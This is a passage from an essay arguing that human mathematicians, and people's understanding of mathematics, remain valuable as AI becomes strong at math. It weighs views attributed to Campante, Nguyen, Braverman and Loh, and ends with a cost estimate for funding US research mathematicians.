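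The argument from understanding gives each person a reason to learn, but showing that others need her to learn takes another premise, which Campante (2026) supplies in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*. He asks what use knowledge is if people can't understand it well enough to apply it, and infers that experts who can work out what an AI has done may become more valuable. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind and the other critic in Proofs and Prompts, answers that understanding is partly a luxury. Finding one's longitude at sea once took great expertise, and now anyone with a satellite receiver can do it. Nguyen is right about tools that have proved reliable over decades, but nobody yet knows the limits of new results, so Campante is right about those unless a machine can explain the limits and people have grounds to trust the explanation.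 Even where experts are needed, they would be interpreting inventions that a machine had made.

The argument about goals shows that society needs people's decisions, even if it could do without their inventions. Machines cannot replace people as the ones whose wishes count, so a society that wants to serve its members has to find out what they want. Braverman adds that even if AI is "the last invention we ever need", keeping people in charge of it will require many people across government and industry who understand mathematics. Like Loh's case for experts at every control point, this is an argument about safety. It would justify teaching people to invent even if society never used their inventions.

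Keeping such people would be cheap. Braverman estimates that the United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians. At $200,000 each, they would cost $1.6 billion a year, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.
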